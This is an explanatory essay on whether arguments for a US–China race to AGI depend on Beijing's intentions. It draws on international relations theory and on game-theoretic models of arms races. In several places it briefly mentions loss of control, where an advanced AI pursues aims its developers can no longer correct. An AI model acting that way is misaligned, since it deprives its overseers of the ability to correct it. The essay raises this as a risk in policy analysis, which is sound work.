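# Does the case for a US–China AI race depend on what China intends?

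## The question and the two main answers

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and many American officials and company heads describe their relationship as a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to" artificial general intelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. A year later the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this account took hold and warns that it could cause the race it assumes. But after a summit in late September 2026, the two governments agreed to continue discussing superintelligence and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents,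 according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

People disagree about how much the case for a US–China AI race depends on the Chinese government's aims. One view is that it depends on them little or not at all. Each country fears what the other might do with very powerful AI, and neither can be sure what the other will do, which is enough to make both hurry. The opposing view is common among China specialists (researchers who work from Chinese-language sources, institutions and contacts). They argue that how likely a race is, and which American policies make sense, depend on what Beijing wants and what it believes about Washington.

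### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Definitions vary, and the usual Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", which is much more modest. Superintelligence, still hypothetical, is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. One worry is that the first country to build it might gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on every rival. The other is loss of control, in which an advanced AI system pursues aims its developers can no longer correct.

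Fear alone might start a race, as it could between two neighbours who barely know each other. After a burglary on their street, Anna buys a large guard dog so she can sleep soundly. Ben can see that the dog could hurt his children (its capability), but he can't tell whether Anna would ever let it loose (her intention). So he buys a bigger dog, which worries Anna, and she starts looking for a second one. Scholars of international relations call this spiral a security dilemma: steps one side takes to protect itself make another less secure, so the other responds in kind.

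Whether the neighbours can get out of it depends partly on what they want. If Anna would give up her dog once she was sure Ben would give up his, she is security-seeking. If Ben would keep his dog even then, because he wants to control the street, he is dominance-seeking. Anna might wall in her kennel at her own expense and give Ben the only key. This would be a costly signal, because a neighbour who planned to use her dog against Ben would lose too much by doing it. If they agreed to get rid of the dogs and let each other inspect their yards, the inspections would be verification, a way to check that an agreement is being kept without relying on the other side's word.

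Theorists model such situations as simple games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In a trust game (also called an assurance game or stag hunt), each side prefers restraint if the other restrains and racing if the other races. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the advocates' case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then revises the payoffs to reflect its objections to that case. The table shows the American payoffs in both versions; higher numbers are better.

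| Outcome | Payoff to the United States, as advocates of racing see it | Payoff after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the United States races | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only China races | 0 | 0 |

Racing is the better American choice in either case under the advocates' numbers, since it is worth 4 rather than 3 if China holds back and 2 rather than 0 if China races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race because they think it would raise the risk of catastrophe. They lower the value of racing alone because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. Racing alone then gains nothing over mutual restraint. If racing alone were worth even slightly less than 3, the game would become a trust game, and the best American choice would depend on what China was going to do.

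### Predicting a race and recommending one

The word "race" covers two claims that people often treat as one. The race prediction is the claim that the United States and China will compete to build AGI or superintelligence first. The race prescription is the claim that the United States should try to build it first, accepting the downsides of haste.

The prediction that the US and China will race can be true even if the advice to race is bad. Suppose both governments believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the other. Each then has a strong motive to hurry, and a forecaster could reasonably bet on a race. But the same belief gives the country that is falling behind a reason to attack its rival's data centres before the rival finishes, and hurrying leaves developers less time to learn how to control what they are building. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap*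 (2025) argues along roughly these lines that the assumptions that motivate a race also make racing self-defeating.

Some people make one of the two claims without the other. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published a detailed scenario of AGI development that predicts a US–China race without endorsing it, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, calls the rivalry "a classic prisoner's dilemma" in which neither country wants to brake first, and concludes that the two should reach a mutual agreement. His position is consistent, because in a prisoner's dilemma a country that has to choose alone does best to race, but both then get a payoff of 2 when they could have had 3. Both therefore gain if they can bind themselves and verify that the other complies.

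The prescription needs more premises than the prediction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four that its supporters typically rely on: AGI is feasible soon; a country that controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive advantage; a country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and some other country is racing or is likely to. Only the last is directly about China's conduct. Advocates who say that China's intentions do not matter therefore need to explain how their case works without that premise, or how they can establish it without studying what Beijing wants.

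### Three ways in which intentions might not matter

The claim that intentions do not matter comes in three strengths, and evidence against one need not touch the others.

The boldest claim is that China's aims make no difference. In the advocates' column of the table, the United States does better by racing even against a China that has no interest in AGI, so it doesn't need to know what China intends. A variant is that fear would push any Chinese government into the race, however peaceful its aims. Tegmark's explanation is of this kind, since he mentions only what each side fears from the other. The reasoning of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is partly of this kind too. In a passage that opens Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows, because projects tied to the Chinese Communist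 Party would not slow and would pull ahead. Mateusz, in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, observes that advocates of racing more often assert that China would race anyway than argue that a race is worth provoking. He also relays the journalist Garrison Lovely's criticism that the congressional commission cited no evidence of a Chinese government plan to gain a decisive advantage through AGI.

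Two kinds of evidence would refute this claim. The first would show that the advocates are wrong about the American payoffs, because racing alone is no better for the United States than mutual restraint once the risks of war and loss of control are counted. The second would be historical cases in which governments had a similar fear of a rival and the means to race, but acted differently because they wanted different things.

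A more moderate claim is that intentions matter but outsiders cannot know them well enough to act on them. Theorists of international relations have long argued over this. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a 2025 debate between an imaginary Believer and an imaginary Skeptic about China's AGI ambitions, shows the difficulty. The Skeptic cites Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who said that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition". The Believer answers that Ding was being diplomatic to avoid alarming Washington further. Ding could have said this whether or not China was racing. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* summarises another reason for doubt, from critics who say that China has a long history of dissembling in arms control and military talks.

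Refuting the claim that aims are unknowable would require cases in which analysts, using only what they had at the time, judged a rival's aims accurately enough to choose better policies than they would have chosen in ignorance. Costly signals would help analysts make such judgements, because they are harder to fake than speeches. The judgements need not be certain, and how reliable they must be depends on the decision. Being right seven times in ten may be enough for deciding whether to open talks but far too little for deciding whether to dismantle a programme.

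Finally, one can accept that analysts can read China's aims today and still object that those aims may change before an American response could take effect. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose 2024 essays made the best-known case for racing, argues in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* that China has a clear path to competing once its leaders take AGI seriously. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the better of the debate but cautioned that this could change. The journalist Derek Thompson, who interviewed a dozen experts for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), has since reported weakening confidence in the old view that China's government and labs were not devoting serious resources to AGI. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the Communist Party's theory journal warned in November 2026 that AI in an "intelligence explosion",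 a runaway process of self-improvement, could threaten human survival. That warning could make a Chinese race more or less likely, but it suggests that official thinking can change within a year or two.

This objection depends on whether China, after changing its aims, could gain a dangerous lead before Washington noticed the change and responded. If Washington would reliably have enough time, the United States can act on China's present aims and keep watch, and the objection fails. According to ChinaTalk, the sign to watch for is the government or large investors pulling scattered resources together while the tone of public statements changes. The objection would be hard to answer if China could change its aims in secret, or if AI progress became so fast that a few months decided the outcome.

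### The specialists' answer

Thompson often hears people in the AI industry argue that America must slow down before it builds something it cannot control, but that it cannot slow down unless China does. China will not slow down, they say, so America cannot. He adds that many who defend this conclusion begin by saying they are not experts on China. Yet the conclusion depends on their claim that China will not slow down.

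The specialists' case, in its best form, is that better knowledge of China's aims and beliefs changes estimates of how likely a race is, and of how much each American policy is worth, by enough to change decisions. It does not require that China be friendly, or that anyone can read Xi Jinping's mind. The table can illustrate this. The argument that racing is always the better choice assumes that China's choice does not depend on America's. Suppose instead that Beijing watches what Washington does, and that an American race would make a Chinese one certain. Racing then yields 2 on the advocates' own numbers, while restraint yields 3 if China also holds back and 0 if it does not. Restraint is therefore better on average if the chance that China would race anyway is below one in three, or below two in three on the revised numbers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the order of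 their payoffs means much, so nobody should take these thresholds literally. But some threshold exists, and Washington needs to estimate what China would do if America held back in order to know whether the chance is above or below it.

Beijing's beliefs about Washington also matter. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* goes further, suggesting that China might act pre-emptively if it took the threat of Western domination through AI seriously. Suspicion can also undermine conciliatory moves. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Beijing has dismissed some recent warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and regards calls to slow development as an attempt to hold China back. Even a sincere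 American offer of a joint slowdown would be less likely to succeed if Beijing took it for a trick, or if Beijing thought it was about to win. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, told a panel that China remains close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which, as VOA reports, complicates any talks on cooperation.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke put the specialists' position firmly in The Wire China in September 2025, arguing that China was not then racing towards AGI. They wrote that most influential policy advisers in Beijing doubted that AGI was imminent, that the leadership had not made it a national target, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They concluded that understanding China's strategy would create opportunities for cooperation that the race story rules out.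 Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society warns in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that a strategy based on an incomplete understanding of China could lead to outcomes far worse than the threat it addresses. In his interview with Thompson, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace accepts that the prisoner's dilemma is real but doubts that superintelligence would give China a decisive advantage. He also says that the two countries tell different stories about what AI is for.

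Other specialists read China's aims quite differently, so one can believe that knowing more about China matters without believing that China is benign. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that he is an outlier in thinking that Chinese firms are more committed to AGI than most people believe. If these analysts are right, knowing more about China could strengthen the argument for racing. The answer may also depend on which people in China one means. ChinaTalk objects that the question "Is China racing to AGI?" assumes a single actor, when some company founders dream of AGI, officials put practical uses first, and investors waver between the two.

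## What international relations theory says about unknown intentions

The idea that fear alone can drive countries into an arms race is much older than AI. The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in a 1950 article. Groups that live side by side with no authority above them cannot know what their neighbours intend. Herz thought this uncertainty was enough to start a spiral like Anna and Ben's, whether people are peaceful or aggressive by nature.

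Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), explained the trap with a story from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes. They would all rather eat stag, but a hunter who suspects that someone else will leave does better to chase a rabbit himself. If he voices his suspicion, the others have more reason to leave too. This is the trust game described earlier. Jervis thinks international politics is harder than the hunt, partly because of the security dilemma. For example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut Germany off from its colonies, whether or not Britain meant to use it that way.

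Jervis also cites a 1903 British army memo in which W. G. Nicholson compared three outcomes near the border of Persia and Afghanistan: Britain alone builds a railway to Seistan, Russia alone builds one, or both do. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would, and Jervis points out that this omission strongly biased the analysis. Comparing only winning, losing and running level in an AI race likewise leaves out the possibility that neither country races.

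### The premise that carries the argument

John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago took this reasoning furthest. In his 2001 book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, he derives competition from five premises:

1. No authority stands above states to protect them.
2. Every great power has some ability to attack others.
3. No state can be certain that another will not use that ability against it.
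4. Survival is the main goal of every great power.
5. Great powers act rationally in pursuing it.

Mearsheimer concludes from these premises that even a state that wants only to survive will try to become much stronger than its rivals, because strength protects it whatever they turn out to want. His theory, known as offensive realism, does not assume that states want to dominate each other. If it is right, Washington would learn little from discovering that China seeks security rather than dominance, since China would try to get ahead in either case.

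The claim that intentions do not matter depends on the premise about certainty. The other four premises are compatible with peace, because two states that knew each other to be harmless could live side by side with no authority above them. The premise about certainty can be read in two ways. The weak reading is that complete certainty is impossible, which is true but proves little. Ben, the neighbour with the dog, can't be certain that the postman won't attack him, but he wouldn't buy a dog for that reason. Mearsheimer's conclusion requires a stronger reading, that states' doubts about each other are always serious enough, given the harm a mistake would do, to make restraint unwise. Whether that is true depends on how much states can learn about each other and how vulnerable they are, so it could be true of only some rivals.

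Mearsheimer also offers his theory as advice, because he thinks states that follow it are more likely to survive. Applied to AI, the advice assumes that racing improves a country's chances of survival. Someone who expects a race to end in loss of control over AI can agree with his prediction without accepting his advice.

### When the dilemma is severe

Jervis asks why, if the security dilemma is so general, "we are not all dead". Part of his answer is that states differ in how badly a betrayal would hurt them. A hunter who will starve if he misses a meal will leave a stag hunt to chase a rabbit even if he trusts his companions, while a well-fed one can wait and see. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could tolerate small upheavals in Europe because it had time to stop an aggressor who had revealed himself, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, did not. Jervis describes the American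 debate over the hydrogen bomb as a disagreement about the same kind of vulnerability. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

Jervis then identifies two features of military technology that make the dilemma better or worse. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has it when destroying the other side's forces and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. This depends on how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival puts into forces that could attack, and on whether a state gains by striking first. The second is whether the weapons that protect a state also enable it to attack. A tank, unlike a fortress, can be used to invade as well as to defend. Together, the two features give four possible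 worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and defence look alike | Doubly dangerous: a state that wants only safety arms as an aggressor would, and striking first may pay | The dilemma exists but is mild, because states can protect themselves without threatening others very much |
| Attack and defence look different | States can show peaceful aims by the weapons they choose, but aggression may still pay | Doubly safe: states can protect themselves and show that they want no more than that |

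On this account, how much intentions matter depends on the technology. In the doubly dangerous world, security-seeking and dominance-seeking states buy the same weapons, so a rival can't tell them apart by their arsenals and has good reason to fear both. Where offensive and defensive weapons look different, the two kinds of state have reason to behave differently, and a rival can learn about their intentions by watching them.

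### Where AGI would fall

If AGI gave its first owner a decisive advantage, it would belong in the doubly dangerous world. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that a very advanced AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defence possible. Either would remove the threat of nuclear retaliation that now protects both countries. A state that fell behind might have no chance to catch up, so, like the starving hunter, it could not risk waiting to see what its rival wanted. The structural case, which derives competition from the states' situation rather than their aims, is strongest under these conditions.

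Even in this world, the danger of losing control of AI complicates the conclusion. Jervis notes that if mutual competition is the worst outcome for both sides, the game becomes Chicken, in which a player who expects the other to press on does better to give way. A country that thought a two-sided race would probably end in human extinction might even prefer to lose. Its best choice would then depend on its rival's intentions, specifically how determined the rival was to keep racing.

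AGI might also give no country a decisive advantage. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers will remain vulnerable to each other. To disarm a well-prepared rival, an attacker would have to find and destroy almost all of its nuclear weapons at once, using a plan it could not test under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep its systems off the internet and find other ways to deliver a bomb. So even a country that AGI had made far richer and stronger in conventional arms could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one.

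Jervis treated secure nuclear forces as equivalent to a defensive advantage, because an attacker who knows he will be destroyed gains nothing by attacking. If Fearon is right, AGI therefore falls under the milder case, in which defence has the advantage but the two sides' systems look alike. Washington could then safely wait for better evidence of what Beijing was doing.

The obstacles Fearon describes are practical, and greater intelligence would not automatically remove them. But his case is more convincing for AGI at about human level than for superintelligence. He questions whether anyone can usefully define superintelligence if, by hypothesis, we can't conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat may be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They also say a lead might not be decisive because spies might steal the winner's advances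 before it could use them.

What leaders believe may matter more than whether they are right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Kreps and colleagues collection, points out that a government might attack because it feared a disarming strike that was technically impossible. Before the First World War, European general staffs similarly believed that attack had the advantage, and they learned in the trenches that it did not. Predicting what Beijing will do therefore requires knowing whether Chinese leaders think AGI would be decisive, even if their ultimate aims are irrelevant.

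AGI is hard to classify as clearly defensive. An AI system that finds flaws in a power grid's software can help the operator repair them or help an enemy exploit them, and examining the system wouldn't show which use was intended. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the Kreps and colleagues collection, say that AI's civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. Nuclear technology has a narrower range of uses and needs facilities that outsiders can observe. Inspectors checking what a rival's AI was for would have to look into the rival's military and commercial secrets, which few governments would allow. Analysts also can't count AI as they count missiles, and Rendall and colleagues warn that two countries could each overestimate their own strength as a result.

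Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. In Jervis's terms, this would move AI towards the worlds where attack and defence look different. It might work for drones or targeting systems. But people expect a decisive advantage to come from a general system, which a government could train for science and business and later use for war, so labelling its military applications would offer limited reassurance.

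### Whether great powers can read each other

Even where technology leaves room for restraint, a state needs some idea of how its rival will use that technology. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, Sebastian Rosato (2014) argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions, by which he means its plans about threatening or using force over the medium to long term. In a 2015 policy brief for International Security, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, he reasons that even in a democracy only a handful of people know those plans, and they can keep them secret or lie about them.

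Rosato then argues that indirect clues are unreliable too. A state's goals are hard to establish, and scholars with access to the archives still argue over whether imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or dominance. He says that even a correct answer might not help, because a state that wants only security may plan to get it by eliminating its rivals. Proof that China's aims are defensive therefore might not show that it will not race. Rosato also rejects shared ideology as a basis for trust, citing Germany's war against four other liberal great powers in 1914–18, although whether imperial Germany was liberal is open to dispute. He does not think democracy is a reliable sign of peaceful intentions either, because leaders who want a war can use their authority and access to information to get round a peaceful public.

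Rosato argues that behaviour is also an unreliable guide to intentions. Great powers rarely make deep arms cuts, because these would leave them vulnerable. At the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, governments could not distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. Past restraint is informative only if the leaders, their goals and their circumstances stay the same. All states also have reasons to mislead. Aggressors try to look peaceful, while peaceful states may try to look dangerous to deter attack. Rosato concludes that intense competition between the United States and China is virtually inevitable if China completes its rise.

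Rosato's argument supports the claim that China's aims are unknowable, but not the stronger claim that they make no difference. In the brief for International Security, he accepts that great powers are more likely to stay on good terms if they are confident of each other's peaceful intentions. So he thinks intentions would matter if anyone could know them.

Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen, who had each defended a way of judging a rival's intentions that Rosato rejects, replied to him in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). Glaser had argued in the 1990s that states can reveal their motives through their military policy. In a 1997 article, "Sheep in Sheep's Clothing", Kydd argued that states seeking only security can usually prove it with costly signals, and that democracies' open politics helps outsiders see what they want. Haas had linked leaders' sense of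 threat to how far their ideologies differ, and Owen had argued that liberal democracies come to trust one another. Haas's and Owen's theories give little reason to expect trust between the US and China, whose political systems differ so much. Any hope that the two countries can reassure each other therefore rests mainly on the signals that Glaser and Kydd describe.

In a chapter of his 2021 book, *Against Optimism*, Rosato later responded to the suggestion that many weak clues might add up to a reliable judgement, along with other grounds for confidence. Combining clues helps only if they don't all share the same weakness. Ten speeches by Chinese officials could all mislead in the same way if one government department approved them. A speech, a company's hiring plans and the electricity supply to a data centre are harder to falsify together.

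In the same book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Rosato examines cases that others treat as examples of trust, including Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906 and the superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He finds that the governments remained acutely uncertain about each other and competed for security. But some forms of competition are much more dangerous than others. Britain responded to growing American power by conceding much of its position in the Western Hemisphere, and to growing German power by building battleships. If Britain was uncertain about both countries, uncertainty alone cannot explain the different responses. Geography, Britain's other commitments and its estimates of what each country wanted could all help explain them. To show that intentions played no part, Rosato would need to rule out those estimates.

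### When a security-seeking state should hold back

Glaser's own theory does not require states to be confident about each other's intentions. In his 1994 article "Realists as Optimists" and his later work, he argues that cooperation can be a form of self-help. A state that wants security should weigh the risk that the other side will cheat and gain an advantage if it restrains itself against the risk that competing will lose it the arms race or frighten a rival that would otherwise have left it alone. It should hold back when competing is more dangerous. Which option is more dangerous depends on the state's power, on whether defence has the advantage and can be distinguished from attack, and on what each side believes about the other's motives.

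Glaser applied this to China in a 2011 article in *Foreign Affairs*, arguing that the Pacific Ocean and both countries' nuclear weapons should allow each to feel fairly safe. AGI would undermine his optimism if it cancelled nuclear deterrence, but would leave it mostly intact if Fearon is right. Glaser's later essay *Fear Factor* (2024) distinguishes greedy rivals from insecure ones. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state by building military strength and showing resolve, but with an insecure state the same measures may increase the fear that makes it dangerous. An American effort to lead in AI might therefore restrain China if it is greedy, but might provoke the Chinese programme that Washington fears if it is insecure.

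Reassuring an insecure rival can be risky, however. Evan Montgomery points out in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (2006) that a security-seeking state often has to make itself more vulnerable to prove its motives. A promise to be careful with AI would convince nobody because Washington would give up little by making it. Closing its largest training projects might convince Beijing, but it would also give Beijing the lead if China was racing in secret. Believable reassurance is therefore riskiest when AGI would be decisive, which is when both countries would most need it.

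Jervis describes two ways to reduce that risk. Inspection can relieve immediate fears and warn of later dangers, though it can't guarantee that a state will never become aggressive. Governments can also divide a large bargain into many small ones, so that both can check the result of each before going on and neither loses much if the other cheats. The channel for reporting AI incidents that the US and China agreed to set up in September 2026 could be a small step of this kind. But small steps work only if no single act of cheating can be decisive, and an AI project that improved itself very quickly might be decisive.

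Intentions may also change, which makes this harder. Jervis writes that leaders "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path", and Rosato regards future intentions as a far greater problem than present ones. A state that is cautious because it is weak may become bolder as it grows stronger, even if its goals stay the same. In a 2026 exchange about China's wider aims, *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues) includes the argument that Beijing's tolerance for risk has risen with its capabilities, whatever one thinks of its goals. The problem applies equally to the United States, since Beijing can't know who will be president when an American company builds superintelligence.

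With ordinary weapons, a country can often rearm if a rival turns hostile. If one country gained a lasting decisive advantage, its rival would lose that option and would have to trust the winner's present leaders and all their successors. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might solve this by letting countries make binding commitments that they cannot make now. But the two governments would need the commitment before either had won, and the technology might arrive too late to help.

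### The race story and superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues apply these ideas to the present rivalry. They argue that China is not yet bent on racing, citing its public words and conduct and the fact that secrecy and technology controls have not so far reached the level seen in the nuclear arms race. They also doubt that Washington has consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by allowing Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions. They say much of the lobbying for a race comes from American technology companies that stand to benefit.

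They count three dangers in such a race: the United States might lose it, it might lead to war, and humanity might lose control of AI. They see reasons to doubt that it would lead to war, since policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and few leaders would attack a nuclear power over computer research that seemed harmless. But they also see reasons for concern. The United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would add to the danger.

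This account partly supports both sides of the debate. If talk of a race drew China into one, as Rendall and colleagues warn it might, the cause could be fear of American domination rather than new ambition. Herz and Jervis would expect a security-seeking state to react this way. But in that case, whether the race begins depends on what Beijing believes about AI and about Washington, and China specialists study those beliefs.

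The account is harder to reconcile with the view that uncertainty alone is enough to cause a race. Beijing has been uncertain about American intentions for decades, yet on this reading it is not racing to superintelligence. A structural theorist could offer three explanations. China may be racing in secret, and its public behaviour is weak evidence against this because it would have reason to hide a race. It may lack the chips to compete, whatever its aims. Or its leaders may not believe that superintelligence is near or would be decisive, in which case the pressure to race would begin once they did. A theorist who accepts this last explanation concedes much of what the specialists claim, but treats China's beliefs about the technology as more important than whether its aims are peaceful. Theory cannot establish which of the three is correct. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions*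 describes evidence from China itself, as opposed to deduction and comparative history, as the "gold standard" for judging the country's goals.

Jervis explains how a state that wrongly sees a rival as aggressive can take the rival's reaction as proof that it was right. In 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". Acheson assumed everyone could see that the alliance was defensive, so he thought a Soviet objection could only be a sign of guilt. An American who regards the US AI programme as obviously defensive would probably take a Chinese crash programme as proof that China had wanted dominance all along, even if fear had caused it. Jervis also warns of the opposite mistake, which British leaders made in the 1930s. They thought that mutual fear had helped cause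 the First World War, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances.

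## Mathematical models of a race against a rival whose aims are uncertain

Verbal arguments about the security dilemma don't specify how much fear is enough to start a race. Even invented numbers can show what the answer depends on. Suppose the United States must decide whether to race to superintelligence before it knows what China will do. It values mutual restraint most, at 4, followed by racing alone at 3, a mutual race at 2, and holding back while China races at 0. These payoffs describe a trust game, whereas advocates of racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma.

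Let q be the probability that China races. If the United States holds back, it gets 4 when China does the same and 0 when China races, an average of 4 − 4q. If it races, it gets 3 when China holds back and 2 when China races, an average of 3 − q. Holding back is better when q is below one third. An American official who puts the chance of a Chinese race at 20% should therefore favour restraint (3.2 against 2.8), and a colleague who accepts the same payoffs but puts the chance at 50% should favour racing (2.5 against 2).

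Changing one payoff can make China's behaviour irrelevant to the choice.

| Outcome | Trust game | Winning alone is worth more | A mutual race risks loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Only the United States races | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Only China races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best American choice | Hold back if q is below 1/3 | Race, whatever q is | Hold back, whatever q is |

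If racing alone is worth 5, racing averages 5 − 3q, which is more than the 4 − 4q from holding back, whatever the value of q. If racing alone is worth 3 again but a mutual race is worth −1, racing averages 3 − 4q, which is 1 less than holding back. So two people who both think China's intentions make no difference could give Washington opposite advice. Research on China would not settle their argument, because they disagree about what superintelligence would do for the country that built it and how easily that country could lose control of it.

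The last column contains a doubtful assumption. It makes a mutual race much worse because of the danger of losing control, but leaves the payoff at 0 if only China races, even though a Chinese project could also lose control of its AI. Suppose the danger is the same whether one country races or both do, and subtract 3 from the trust-game payoff for every outcome in which anyone races. Racing alone is then worth 0, a mutual race −1, and holding back alone −3, so restraint is better when q is below two thirds. The danger makes Washington willing to hold back under more suspicion than in the trust game, but its best choice again depends on China's. Restraint is right even against a China that is certain to race only if joining the race is worse for the United States than losing it.

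### When each side fears the other's fear

Any value of q combines a guess about what China wants with a guess about what China expects. Suppose that 10% of the possible versions of China consistent with analysts' evidence seek dominance and would race in any case. If the other 90%, which seek security, all held back, q would be 0.1 and Washington could comfortably hold back too. But if 40% of those security-seeking versions would race because they distrust Washington, q is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.46, and the United States races too.

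The United States would still race if it knew for certain that China wanted only security. The probability that China races, q, would fall from 0.46 to 0.40, but this is above the one-third threshold for the United States to race, because fear could still lead China to race. Reducing that fear would do more to prevent a race than learning China's aims. Even with a 10% chance that China seeks dominance, the United States would hold back if the chance that a security-seeking China was frightened enough to race were below about 26%. That chance depends on what Beijing expects Washington to do, which Washington can influence.

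Beijing can make the same calculation about the United States. If its leaders work out that a q of 0.46 will make Washington race, more of the cautious Chinas will race as well, and q will rise further. How far it rises above the initial 40% depends on how many governments are close to changing their minds.

### How a few committed racers can make a race certain

In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004) worked out when such a spiral makes an arms race certain. In their general model of arms races, two governments simultaneously decide whether to acquire new weapons. Each government knows its own cost of arming, c, but not its rival's. The cost can be political or moral as well as financial.

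If neither government arms, both get 0. A government that arms alone gets μ − c, where μ is the value of being ahead and c is that government's cost of arming. If both arm, each gets −c. A government that stays unarmed while its rival arms loses d, which is larger than any possible cost of arming, so the best reply to a rival that arms is to arm too. A government with a cost below μ is a committed racer, which arms whatever its rival does. The others prefer that neither government arms.

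Suppose that d is 10, that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, and that μ is 0.4. Committed racers then make up 5% of possible governments. A government facing that 5% risk expects arming to bring it 0.95 × 0.4 in advantage and prevent 0.05 × 10 in losses, a total benefit of 0.88. Every government with a cost below 0.88 will therefore arm, which is 11% of them. That raises the risk to 11%, at which 18% will arm. Repeating the calculation gives 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%. Because these rounds are steps in reasoning, leaders could go through all of them in an afternoon and then decide to arm, even though 95% of possible governments would have preferred peace.

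Baliga and Sjöström call the requirement for this result the multiplier condition. It holds if F(c) × d is at least c at every level of cost, where F(c) is the share of possible governments with a cost below c. Any government that expects all those with lower costs to arm then has good reason to arm as well. When the condition holds, a mutual arms race is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that neither side would want to abandon alone. This is true however rare the committed racers are, as long as there are some.

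The condition fails if governments with low costs are scarce enough. Suppose most possible governments find arming expensive, so that F(c) is (c/8)², and set μ at about 1.8 to keep committed racers at 5%. The same chain of reasoning now stops when about 12% of governments arm. Everyone arming is still an equilibrium, since a government that is sure its rival will arm must arm too, but it is no longer the only one. Both examples have the same share of committed racers, but this one has fewer governments that are only slightly less eager to arm. Showing only that China is very unlikely to be bent on dominance therefore doesn't establish which example applies.

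Two of Baliga and Sjöström's other findings support the China specialists. First, the spiral needs wide uncertainty. If nearly all the plausible governments have about the same cost of arming, and that cost is well above the gain from being ahead, the multiplier condition fails. Second, contagion cannot occur if one side's preferences are common knowledge, meaning that both sides know them, both know that the other knows, and so on. Good research on China could help to narrow the uncertainty. But a secret briefing in Washington would not create common knowledge, because Beijing would also have to know that Washington had understood it. Rosato, who thinks that great powers cannot read each other's intentions, would doubt that the two governments could reach common knowledge.

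### What talk can do

Treaties without an enforcer are only words. Every government in Baliga and Sjöström's model wants its rival to stay unarmed, so all of them might claim to be peaceful, and nobody would learn anything. Baliga and Sjöström prove that a race would still be certain under the most obvious arrangement, in which the governments keener to arm call themselves hawks and the more reluctant ones call themselves doves.

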